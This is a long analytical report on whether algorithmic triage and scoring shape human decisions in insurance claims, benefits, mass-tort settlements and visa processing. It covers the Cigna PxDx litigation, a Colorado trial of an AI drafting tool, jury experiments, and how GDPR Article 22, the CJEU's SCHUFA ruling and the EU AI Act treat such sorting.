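Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. His own doctor had ordered the test because he had bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient could hardly prove one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

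His case suggests that more human attention might not have fixed the problem. The second doctor had a specific reason, so somebody had apparently looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer. That doctor may have deferred to the first refusal or faithfully followed a bad coverage rule, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

Few patients go as far as van Terheyden. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. Critics sometimes infer a high error rate from appeals against a different kind of refusal. ProPublica later reported that the chair of a congressional committee had cited Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about 80% of the time. Those refusals concern permission before treatment, and people who appeal probably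 have stronger cases than people who don't.

Patients have sued Cigna in California. Their central complaint, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), is that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued, among other things, that two of the named plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves, with permission to amend them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies both that its decisions broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm", though that label makes little difference to a doctor who receives a batch of mismatched claims.

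By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides asked the court to let the remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents may well show how often medical directors departed from the software, but so far the court has not ruled on whether their reviews were adequate. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

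### Draft questions for unemployment claims

In 2013, Michigan introduced a model to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, which led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people. Colorado's labour department was more careful and tested an AI tool on old claims before using it on new ones. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which a team at Stanford University ran with the department and the US Department of Labor.

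An American worker can usually claim unemployment benefit after losing a job through no fault of their own. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, an adjudicator has to send them questions. Someone who mentions unsafe staffing as a reason for quitting might qualify, but only if the adjudicator finds out what happened. One AI tool suggested topics to follow up, then drafted questions on the ones the adjudicator chose. It ran on a small open language model, so confidential claims data could stay on the state's own system. Its developers had trained the model on 46,000 examples from the state's most experienced adjudicators.

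Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They had the tool in alternate weeks. Most claims went to two adjudicators with it and two without, which produced 788 drafts in total. Six members of the department's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing how each had been written.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
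|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator decided to ask questions | 87% of claims | 87% of claims |
| Average number of questions when they did | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Average drafting time | | 4 seconds less (could be chance) |
| Quality, in 750 comparisons | | No clear difference |

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and half thought it saved time. It didn't, on average.

Reviewers preferred questionnaires written by the AI alone to the ones originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. Magesh and colleagues describe this as significantly better, but there were only 90 comparisons and the difference could be due to chance. More importantly, reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators in the trial wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they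 knew they were in a study. An agency that compared the AI only with its old files would have credited the software with an improvement that people could make without it.

The evidence on reliance is encouraging but limited. Adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it only 1% of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the AI's own, so the editing helped. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of automation bias. But the trial did not plant any faulty drafts or check whether adjudicators asked about issues that the AI had missed, so they could have improved the drafts and still overlooked those issues.

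The extra half a question is evidence that the tool influenced adjudicators. The team assigned it at random, so it caused the difference, and it changed what evidence adjudicators looked for. A triage note seemed to affect emergency doctors in the same way. In Colorado, the influence apparently did no harm to the average questionnaire, and it may have helped some people. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions with it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts.

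Magesh and colleagues suggest on this basis that the tool could help less experienced staff and make adjudicators more consistent. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on two people, whom the team grouped by their answer to a survey, not by experience. The alternating weeks may also have hidden some of the tool's effect, since an adjudicator who learned a good question from the AI one week could reuse it unaided the next.

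The trial's largest gap is that it measured questions, not decisions. No claimant answered the questionnaires, so nobody knows whether an extra question would have changed who received benefits or only given claimants more to fill in. The adjudicators also worked without the backlog that usually makes a ready-made draft tempting. The paper notes both limits and recommends measuring appeals and decision times in actual use.

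### Fraud flags on Universal Credit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, loans that support new claimants until their first benefit payment. Staff then review the flagged requests. In December 2024, The Guardian reported on an internal analysis which found that the model wrongly selected people of some ages, disability statuses, marital statuses and nationalities more than others. The department said that a person always makes the final decision.

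That answer is only partly reassuring. People who need an advance have little money, and even a review that ends in approval can leave them waiting days for the payment. The disparities are also in whom the model selects, and they don't show whether a flag makes staff more likely to refuse.

### Would better reviewers have helped?

The Dutch case is strong evidence that selecting cases can do harm, but weak evidence that a risk score changes how officials judge them. Officials free of any bias might have cleared more families of fraud, and they would not have searched the records of 6,047 Ghanaians. But they would still have had to apply rules that made families owe thousands of euros over a missing signature, and the model would still have stopped payments before they opened a file.

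Cigna's PxDx is the clearest case here of triage determining the outcome, since the company's own forecast for the nerve test shows claims changing from paid to denied. Anchoring or automation bias isn't needed to explain this, because the doctors had 1.2 seconds per claim, too little time to form a judgement that a label could distort. Even an ideal doctor would have signed the same denials in that time. Training the doctors to question the software would have achieved nothing unless they also had far fewer claims to sign.

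Colorado is the only one of these cases with a randomised comparison. It found mild steering in the questions adjudicators asked, but the consequences for claimants are unknown. The evidence described here doesn't show whether steering occurred in Quick Disability Determinations or Universal Credit advances. Both agencies could investigate this by sending some claims to reviewers without telling them what the model predicted, as the SSA's appeals office has already done for a different purpose.

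## What is known about mass-tort claims?

A mass tort is a wrong that injures many people in similar ways, such as selling a faulty hip implant or exposing workers to asbestos. Thousands of injured people may sue the same company. In the US federal courts, a panel of judges can send their cases to a single judge for the stages before trial, which is called multidistrict litigation. Most of the claims settle, and in many settlements the payment depends on the claim's category. Sorting an injury claim can therefore determine how much money the claimant gets, in addition to affecting who reads the claim and for how long, as sorting does for a visa application.

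### From questionnaire to payment

Suppose a man files a mass-tort claim because his metal hip implant failed. He first fills in a questionnaire about the implant, his operations and his medical history. If he can't prove that he received this company's product, his claim may go no further. Lawyers then place the claim in an injury category. Meanwhile, the judge and the lawyers on both sides choose a few claims for early test trials, called bellwether trials. Both sides then use the verdicts in settlement talks over the remaining claims.

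A settlement often comes with a payment grid, which a claims administrator applies to each claimant. Walter's might look like this:

| | Under 60 at first operation | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| One repeat operation | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Repeat operation with lasting complications | $300,000 | $220,000 |

Walter was 63, and the administrator puts him in the first row. He also had a serious infection, but a different hospital treated it and its records are missing from his file. The missing records cost him $110,000. He can ask for a review or appeal, but the reviewer will normally consider only which box his claim belongs in, not what a jury would have awarded him.

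### A test score adjusted for race

The National Football League's settlement with retired players over concussions shows how a sorting rule can decide a claim before anyone considers it individually. The deal, which a federal judge approved in 2015, pays players with dementia and certain other brain diseases according to their diagnosis and age. To claim for dementia, a player takes tests of memory, attention and other abilities, and the examiner compares his scores with those of similar people. Some examiners used a lower baseline for Black players, so a Black player had to score worse than a white one to count as impaired.

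Psychologists commonly convert a raw score like this:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − comparison group's average) / comparison group's standard deviation

Suppose a Black player scores 30 on a memory test, and payment requires a T below 37. If men of his age and education average 45, with a standard deviation of 10, his T is 35 and he qualifies. If the examiner compares him only with Black men, and their average is 40, his T is 40 and he doesn't. (These numbers are invented.)

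Psychologists devised such adjustments partly to avoid diagnosing healthy Black patients as impaired, since test scores also reflect poor schooling and other disadvantages. This aim is reasonable in a clinic, where a false positive can lead to the wrong treatment. In the settlement, however, the adjustments made it harder for Black players to get paid.

Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the league in 2020. According to their lawsuit, the league had appealed against an award to Davenport because his doctor had not adjusted for race. The league denied discriminating and said that doctors could use their own judgement. In 2022 the judge approved a change that removed race from the scoring and let players have old tests rescored. Some players who had failed to qualify then did. The adjustment was already part of the score on the form, so a more careful claims administrator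 would not have solved the problem.

### Trying claims together

Juries have more freedom than claims administrators, so they offer a better test of whether grouping claims changes judgement. In *The consolidation of plaintiffs*, the psychologists Horowitz and Bordens (2000) had 135 adults eligible for jury service watch a five-to-six-hour trial in which the plaintiffs said their work had given them repetitive strain injuries. They randomly assigned participants to a trial with one, two, four, six or ten plaintiffs.

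Participants were more likely to hold the defendant liable when there were more plaintiffs. Awards peaked at four plaintiffs and then began to fall. Participants also processed the evidence less well as the number of plaintiffs grew. Each group had only about 27 people, so the peak at exactly four is less certain than the general pattern.

Some of this could be sound reasoning, since ten people with the same complaint are better evidence of a fault than one. An earlier toxic-chemicals experiment by the same pair found that juries were more likely to blame the defendant when told that hundreds of others claimed injuries. *Mass Torts Problems & Proposals*, a 1999 report by the US courts' research agency, describes that inference as quite rational. But it notes that lawyers have reasons to advertise for clients and accumulate claims, so the number of claimants may partly reflect how much lawyers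 advertised. Sound reasoning also would not explain why participants handled the evidence less well.

The toxic-chemicals experiment, published in 1988, also varied whether juries heard the plaintiffs together or separately, and whether one had much worse injuries than the rest. In a review of jury research, Devine, Clayton and colleagues report that plaintiffs' awards differed less in joint trials, and that the least injured gained the most. According to The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial lawyers, the severely injured plaintiff received less in a joint trial than in a separate one, while the others received more and the total rose.

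So the jurors seem to have pulled the plaintiffs' awards towards each other. Chen and colleagues found the opposite among asylum judges, who became slightly less likely to grant a claim after granting the one before, perhaps because the jurors considered all the plaintiffs at once and could treat them as a group. If so, a reviewer who opens a batch of "similar" claims might decide them more alike, while one who takes them singly might lean away from the previous decision, but neither line of research tested this.

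In another toxic-tort experiment, juries that heard the evidence on cause, fault and damages together found for the plaintiffs more often than juries that heard it in stages. But the juries that heard it in stages awarded 57% more compensation on average, according to Devine and colleagues. Splitting a trial to simplify it could therefore mean that fewer plaintiffs win but those who do receive more.

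In *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) assigned 567 people to juries of six or twelve, in cases with one plaintiff or four. Six-person juries without notes gave the highest compensation to multiple plaintiffs. This suggests that some of the extra compensation comes from jurors losing track of who suffered what, in which case note-taking would be an easy remedy. The study doesn't establish that the lower awards were more accurate, because nobody knows the right award.

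### What happened in real joint trials

*Trials and Tribulations* (Beisner, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counted 73 trials in mass-tort multidistrict litigation over about a decade. Plaintiffs won 36% of the 66 trials with a single plaintiff. In the seven joint trials, 78% of the 32 plaintiffs won. Beisner, Miller and colleagues, defence lawyers writing for a branch of the US Chamber of Commerce, see the difference as evidence that joint trials are unfair to companies.

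The 78% is weaker evidence than it looks. Every joint jury found for all of its plaintiffs or none of them, so the figure comes from seven trials, of which plaintiffs won five. Those five involved only two products, a pelvic sling and a hip implant. With so few trials, the difference from 36% could be due to chance. Judges may also have chosen unusually similar or strong claims to try together.

A larger count has the same selection problem. The Daily BS's *Multiple plaintiffs breed jackpot verdicts, study shows* (2026) reports that plaintiffs won 36 of 42 joint trials over 20 years, compared with 40% to 50% of product liability trials generally. Courts later reduced or reversed several of those verdicts.

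The amounts awarded are more informative than the win rates. In one trial over the Pinnacle hip implant, the jury gave each of four plaintiffs with one implant $500,000 for each kind of harm, including past and future pain, and gave each of the two plaintiffs with implants in both hips $750,000 for each kind. Yet one plaintiff had testified that his hip no longer hurt, and another had testified to sometimes being unable to sleep on one side. DRI (2021), an association of defence lawyers, reports that every plaintiff in a Missouri trial over Johnson & Johnson products received $25 million.

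These juries sorted plaintiffs into one or two groups, much as a payment grid does. But juries can distinguish between individual plaintiffs. In an earlier Pinnacle trial, five plaintiffs received between about $16 million and $50 million each.

### A few verdicts set the price

Test trials are supposed to influence the other claims. The federal judges' manual, quoted by Beisner and colleagues, gives the purpose of these trials as finding "what range of values the cases may have". A company that loses four out of five trials has learned something about the next thousand claims and should offer more to settle them.

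Negotiators might also anchor on the first verdicts even after learning that these were unusual, much as the German legal professionals anchored on dice rolls. But a high settlement after a high verdict doesn't prove anchoring, because a sensible negotiator would also pay more after a high verdict. To distinguish anchoring from sensible negotiation, a researcher would need to know how informative the verdicts were about the remaining claims.

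Early results can also affect how many people file claims. *Mass Torts Problems & Proposals* describes a wave of suits over computer keyboards in the 1990s. Defendants won individual trials in seven jurisdictions, and a commentator from the defence side says new filings then dropped sharply. The trials may have exposed weak claims, or they may have discouraged people with good ones.

How well test verdicts represent the remaining claims depends on who chose the cases. In litigation over MER/29, a cholesterol drug, the manufacturer settled strong claims as they approached trial and won the first three verdicts. Suppose that ten test claims are worth $300,000 each on average, but the best three are worth $700,000 each. If the company settles those three before trial, the other seven average about $129,000. Using that average instead of $300,000 would lower the estimated value of a thousand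 claims by about $171 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers can skew the average upward by putting forward their most sympathetic clients.

The way a judge groups the test cases can also change the result. Plaintiffs' lawyers picked the claim for the first Pinnacle trial from a pool of eight, and lost. The judge then chose five claims to try together. The next three trials were all joint, and they produced verdicts of $502 million, $1.04 billion and $246 million. Beisner and colleagues suggest that the judge wanted to push the company towards a settlement, but this is the defence's interpretation.

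An appeals court threw out the $502 million verdict over serious errors, though it did not count the joint trial among them. The company settled before the court could rule on the other two verdicts. Verdicts that might not have survived an appeal may therefore have helped set the settlement amounts for the other claimants, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Choosing test cases by lot

The obvious remedy is to choose the test cases at random. In 1990, Judge Robert Parker in Texas went further with 2,298 asbestos claims. He divided them into five disease categories and had juries decide damages in 160 sample cases. Each untried claimant was to receive the average award for their disease, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Mass Trial Plan*.

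*Justice Improved* (Saks and Blanck, 1992) argues that giving all claimants in a category the average jury award can be more accurate than giving everyone a trial. Different juries award different amounts on identical evidence, so a single verdict depends partly on which jury hears the case. Averaging removes much of that luck, but it also ignores real differences between claimants, so it helps only if the claims within a category are similar enough.

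If b is the variance of the claims' true values within a category, w is the variance of the verdicts that different juries would give on one claim, and n is the number of sample trials, the average is a better guide for an untried claim when:

b + (b + w)/n < w

A claim's "true value" here means the average award from a very large number of juries. The following invented example has 32 sample trials in a category and a standard deviation of $180,000 between juries:

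| Standard deviation of true values in the category | Typical error with individual trials | Typical error with the category average |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $180,000 | $106,000 |
| $250,000 | $180,000 | $256,000 |

The same reasoning applies to payment grids. Narrow categories treat people more accurately but leave fewer verdicts from which to estimate each payment.

Even a random sample needs checking. Parker's court accepted its sample because the whole group's figures fell within 99% confidence intervals around the sample's figures. Saks and Blanck point out that such wide intervals make a poor match easy to miss, and recommend a test that rejects doubtful samples more readily. They also warn that a good sample can become unrepresentative as some claims settle and new ones arrive. Parker used only two juries, which heard 80 cases each, so one unusually generous jury could have raised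 payments for hundreds of people. Saks and Blanck would use many more juries and assign cases to them at random.

In 1998 an appeal court rejected Parker's plan, holding that the defendant was entitled to have a jury decide each plaintiff's actual damages. The ruling does not prevent random selection of test cases when the results only inform negotiations, or the use of grids that the parties agree to.

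### What AI does now

Saks and Blanck also proposed fitting a mathematical model to the juries' decisions and using it to set damages for untried claims. They cite research on one group of asbestos cases in which fewer than ten facts explained about 90% of the variation in value. Software trained on past settlements could estimate the value of new claims in a similar way, but if badly chosen test trials had depressed those settlements, its estimates would be too low as well.

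In American litigation, the more common use of AI is reading medical records, which can run to thousands of pages for one person. The software extracts diagnoses and dates, writes a chronology, and helps lawyers decide which claims meet the criteria. Much of the public information about these tools comes from the companies that sell them, so it is hard to judge how often the tools miss something. If a tool overlooked Walter's infection, the administrator might never learn that he belonged in the second row.

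German courts have tried AI on large numbers of similar claims, with judges still deciding each case. The higher regional court in Stuttgart introduced OLGA to help with thousands of appeals by owners of diesel cars over emissions cheating. It searches the lower court's judgment and the parties' papers for details such as the engine type, so that judges can group similar appeals and deal with them together. The local court in Frankfurt, which hears many claims from delayed air passengers, tested FRAUKE. It picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and suggests passages from earlier judgments for the judge to reuse.

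Grouping passengers from the same flight makes sense because the delay had the same cause for all of them. But a judge who has just decided forty matching claims, and has a suitable paragraph ready, could overlook an unusual case, such as a passenger whom the airline had already moved to another flight.

None of the studies described here measures whether AI sorting changes what judges or claims administrators decide in mass claims. The jury experiments show that grouping can affect verdicts and awards, but jurors are laypeople who usually hear one trial, while judges in mass claims know the law and see the same dispute hundreds of times. A court could test the effect by randomly assigning some appeals to AI-made groups, leaving the rest in order of arrival, and comparing how often judges notice the facts that set a case apart.

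## Does the law treat triage as part of the decision?

When campaigners challenged the British visa streaming tool in 2020, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024). The case ended before a court could rule on that defence. The distinction matters because European data protection law sets stricter rules for automated decisions than for software that helps a person decide.

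The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, there must be safeguards, and the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

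Suppose Rosa applies for a visa to an EU country and software alone refuses it. The visa office would need a law that authorises this, and she could ask how the software reached its result. If an officer instead signs the refusal after spending eight minutes on her file, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, and she may lose those protections. So an institution can reduce its duties by putting a person at the end of the process, even if that person changes very little.

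European regulators have tried to prevent this. Their guidance, which Davis and Schwemer (2023) quote in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would surely fail this test. Rosa's officer is a harder case, because he has the authority and competence but may never have opened her covering letter.

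According to IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution*, courts and regulators mostly look at the final stage of the process, though they also consider staff training, the chain of approval and the quality of the human involvement. Triage happens at the first stage, so they can easily overlook it.

Some institutions have interpreted "solely" even more narrowly. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used a statistical model to set the grades of students whose exams the pandemic had disrupted. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated because teachers had supplied some of the inputs. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* points out that nearly every system uses some information a person produced, so on this view Article 22 would cover almost nothing.

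This result is odd because the rule came partly from a fear of automation bias, which arises only when a person is still involved in the decision. In its 1992 proposal for the GDPR's predecessor, the European Commission warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

### Five complications

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. They are easiest to see with invented examples:

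- Human input can be adequate in general but absent for some people. A benefits agency's caseworkers read most claims carefully, but its software rejects the lowest-scoring 5% on its own. The agency can truthfully say that people decide most claims, which is no help to that 5%.
- It can be unclear where the decision is. Software marks Rosa's file "complex", an office rule then requires a manager's consent to approve it, and an officer refuses it. The decision could be the refusal, or it could be the label that made approval harder.
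- The law doesn't make clear whether a significant effect has to happen or only has to be possible. A fraud filter checks every family's childcare claim and freezes payments to one in fifty. If possible effects count, the filter makes a significant decision about every family. If only actual effects count, the agency can't know in advance which families Article 22 protects.
- Automation at an early stage can rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. A bank's software caps a customer's loan at €5,000, and an adviser thoughtfully chooses an amount below the cap. However careful the adviser is, the customer can't borrow €20,000.
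- Concentrating on the last step can distract from earlier ones. A court reviewing Rosa's refusal might examine the officer's reasoning closely and never ask why the summary omitted her motorbike.

A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, suggests that the fifth complication in the article may be the most important, because earlier automated steps shape the choices available to the final decision-maker. Binns and Veale doubt that courts and regulators can find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic systems. Two years later, the EU's highest court nevertheless gave a fairly bold answer to the second complication.

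### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman whom the court papers call OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held. It told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It also outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

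In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that division of labour. It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. Its effect was significant because, as the referring German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score that plays "a determining role" in lending is therefore a decision in its own right, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

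The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it.

The law firm Michalsons notes that the ruling allows credit scores of this kind only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, and that the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law provides one.

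Verfassungsblog points out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank relies on it alone, but not when another treats it as one factor among several. This creates a difficulty for SCHUFA, which has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how each bank will use their score.

The test is also hard to apply because a high refusal rate could reflect either the score's influence or accurate sorting. A court therefore needs evidence that lenders relied on the score. The German court had found such reliance, but an applicant challenging a visa office would struggle to prove it.

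The SCHUFA test could also miss a rating that strongly influences officers. In the second invented visa office described earlier, the label effect was large, but more than half of the red applicants still got visas, far short of refusal in "almost all cases". At Croydon, officers approved nearly half of the red visit applications, so the red rating might have failed the test however much it influenced them.

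### Sorting inside one agency

The gap that worried the CJEU arose because the consumer, the scoring company and the bank were separate parties. A visa office that sorts its own applications has both the file and the scoring rules, so it could explain both. The second part of the court's reasoning therefore applies less strongly to internal triage.

The first part doesn't depend on who produces the score. If a score is a decision when a bank buys it, it is presumably still one when the bank calculates it in-house. A similar gap can also remain. If the officer's refusal is the only decision and counts as human, Article 22 gives Rosa no right to an explanation of the label from anyone. The ruling therefore probably extends to sorting inside an agency when the label nearly settles the outcome, but the CJEU has not said so.

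Davis and Schwemer made the broader argument shortly before the ruling. They imagine a tool that helps an official decide a welfare claim by finding similar past cases, and argue that its output could itself be a decision under Article 22. The obvious objection is that the law would then apply despite meaningful human involvement, which would make the word "solely" pointless. They answer that Article 22 would cover only the automated decision, not the human one that follows it. This is a good answer, though much then depends on whether the automated step significantly affected the claimant.

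Dutch courts have considered sorting more directly. According to Davis and Schwemer, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Article 22 covered the automated processing that preceded the dismissal of Uber and Ola drivers. Each company had used its own system on its own drivers, so the ruling supports applying Article 22 when the same organisation sorts the cases and decides them.

An earlier Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court agreed that a risk report significantly affected the person it described. The court left open whether the report was an automated decision, but still considered its effect under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Courts may therefore be able to assess triage under human rights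 law without settling whether it counts as a decision.

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce an automated result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling strengthens the rights of anyone who has received an automated decision, but doesn't settle when internal triage counts as one. In October 2025, Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* noted that further cases on automated decisions were pending.

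### The AI Act and sorting tools

The EU's AI Act regulates tools according to their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but it does not obviously cover a tool like PxDx that refuses claims.

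The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that having a human reviewer doesn't affect whether a tool's purpose is on the list. A provider, meaning the organisation that develops a tool or has it developed, can't take a tool off the list "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The argument that a person makes the decision therefore doesn't work here, although it may under Article 22.

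The provider can still use an exemption in Article 6(3). The tool must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that a tool on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people.

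Freshfields, another law firm, gives classifying documents into fixed categories as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that sorted Rosa's uploads into bank statements and letters would therefore probably qualify. If the software instead marked her "complex" because of her travel history and a recent deposit, it would be evaluating her personal circumstances, which looks like profiling. That would make it high-risk even if the label influenced no one.

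Her summary is harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, a preparatory function linked to a high-risk system stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" how someone examines a case. A summary that an officer reads in place of the documents would probably not meet that condition. The draft also treats several tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a supplier couldn't split its triage into a sorter, a summariser and a note-writer and claim that each was too minor to regulate.

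Whether triage influences reviewers is therefore a legal question as well as a psychological one. A provider must be able to show that an exemption applies, but few institutions have run a trial that would show whether their sorting influences reviewers. The guidelines could change before the Commission adopts them.

The Act also leaves out some triage software, a gap the Jotwell review anticipated in 2022. It regulates AI systems, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Home Office's four-question checklist would probably have fallen outside the Act, even if software had applied it. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated processing that evaluates someone's personal circumstances, whether or not it uses AI.

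### What oversight must achieve, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, known as automation bias, which few other laws name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

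Article 14's goal of keeping reviewers aware of automation bias is modest. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could not accurately report how far they had relied on an AI, and a warning about automation bias would not give them that ability. Article 14 also doesn't mention anchoring or the prevalence effect, and it sets no minimum time per case. A court might treat eight minutes as too little "support" under Article 26, but the article isn't explicit about this.

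None of these high-risk duties binds a visa office or benefits agency in December 2026. The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

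Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models, but they don't require a triage tool to have effective human oversight. For another year, someone in the EU who objects to how their case was sorted will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, discrimination law and ordinary administrative law.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

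| | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | White House budget office memorandum, April 2025 |
| Whom it binds | Public bodies and companies | Federal departments | Federal agencies |
| When it applies | A significant decision has "no meaningful human involvement" | A system assists or replaces an official's judgement | AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects |
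| Effect of a human final decision | Removes the decision from the rule if the involvement is meaningful | None on coverage | Does not in itself remove the tool from the rule |

Britain has kept the EU's basic approach but written the regulators' idea of meaningful human involvement into the law. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. This gives Rosa an argument about her label that the wording of Article 22 doesn't, though the Act sets no threshold for too much influence. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful. But the Act also allows solely automated decisions more freely than before, with safeguards such as a right to contest them.

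The ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, the British data protection regulator's guidance on the older rule, asks organisations to consider how an AI system interacts with reviewers and which options its design creates or prevents. Both questions are useful for assessing triage. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn't apply to our processing?* adds that general data protection duties still apply when a person is involved, so the Home Office could not lawfully ignore fairness or accuracy just because its tool only allocated files.

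As written, Canada's directive is the broadest of the three, because it covers even tools that only assist an official. Each system is assigned a level from one to four through an impact assessment, and at levels three and four a person must make the final decision. IRCC exempts its study-permit triage from this assessment. Whether it is right to do so depends on whether deciding which officer gets a file, and what notes come with it, "assists" that officer's judgement. The notes seem to, since it is hard to see why else the department would include them.

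The American memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer affected people a route of appeal where appropriate. The word "principal" is hard to apply to triage, as the Social Security Administration's fast lane for disability claims shows. The model is probably the main reason a claim moves ahead in the queue, but the medical evidence is the main reason an examiner approves it. The memorandum covers actions as well as decisions, so the agency could reasonably treat the fast lane as high-impact, since the length of the wait matters a great deal to someone who is dying.

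An output can also change an outcome without being its principal basis in any ordinary sense, as dice rolls did in Englich and colleagues' sentencing experiment.

### Do oversight rules protect people or the tools?

The American scholar Ben Green argues that laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and raised two main objections. The first is that people mostly cannot make the corrections the policies expect of them. The second is that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed tools, because an agency can adopt one assuming that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, then blame the reviewer for those that get through.

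Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports their plans for human oversight. The public could then scrutinise that justification. Yorke compared 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they set requirements beyond having a human reviewer, including competence and the power to intervene. But organisations can choose how to carry out and evaluate the review, so an office could formally comply without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

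The usual reply is that human review allows for correction and accountability. Visa officers at Croydon and call screeners in Allegheny County did not always follow the software. An officer can also listen to an explanation about a motorbike and give reasons that a court can examine. On this view, a reviewer is worth having even if they correct the outcome for only one in ten wrongly refused applicants.

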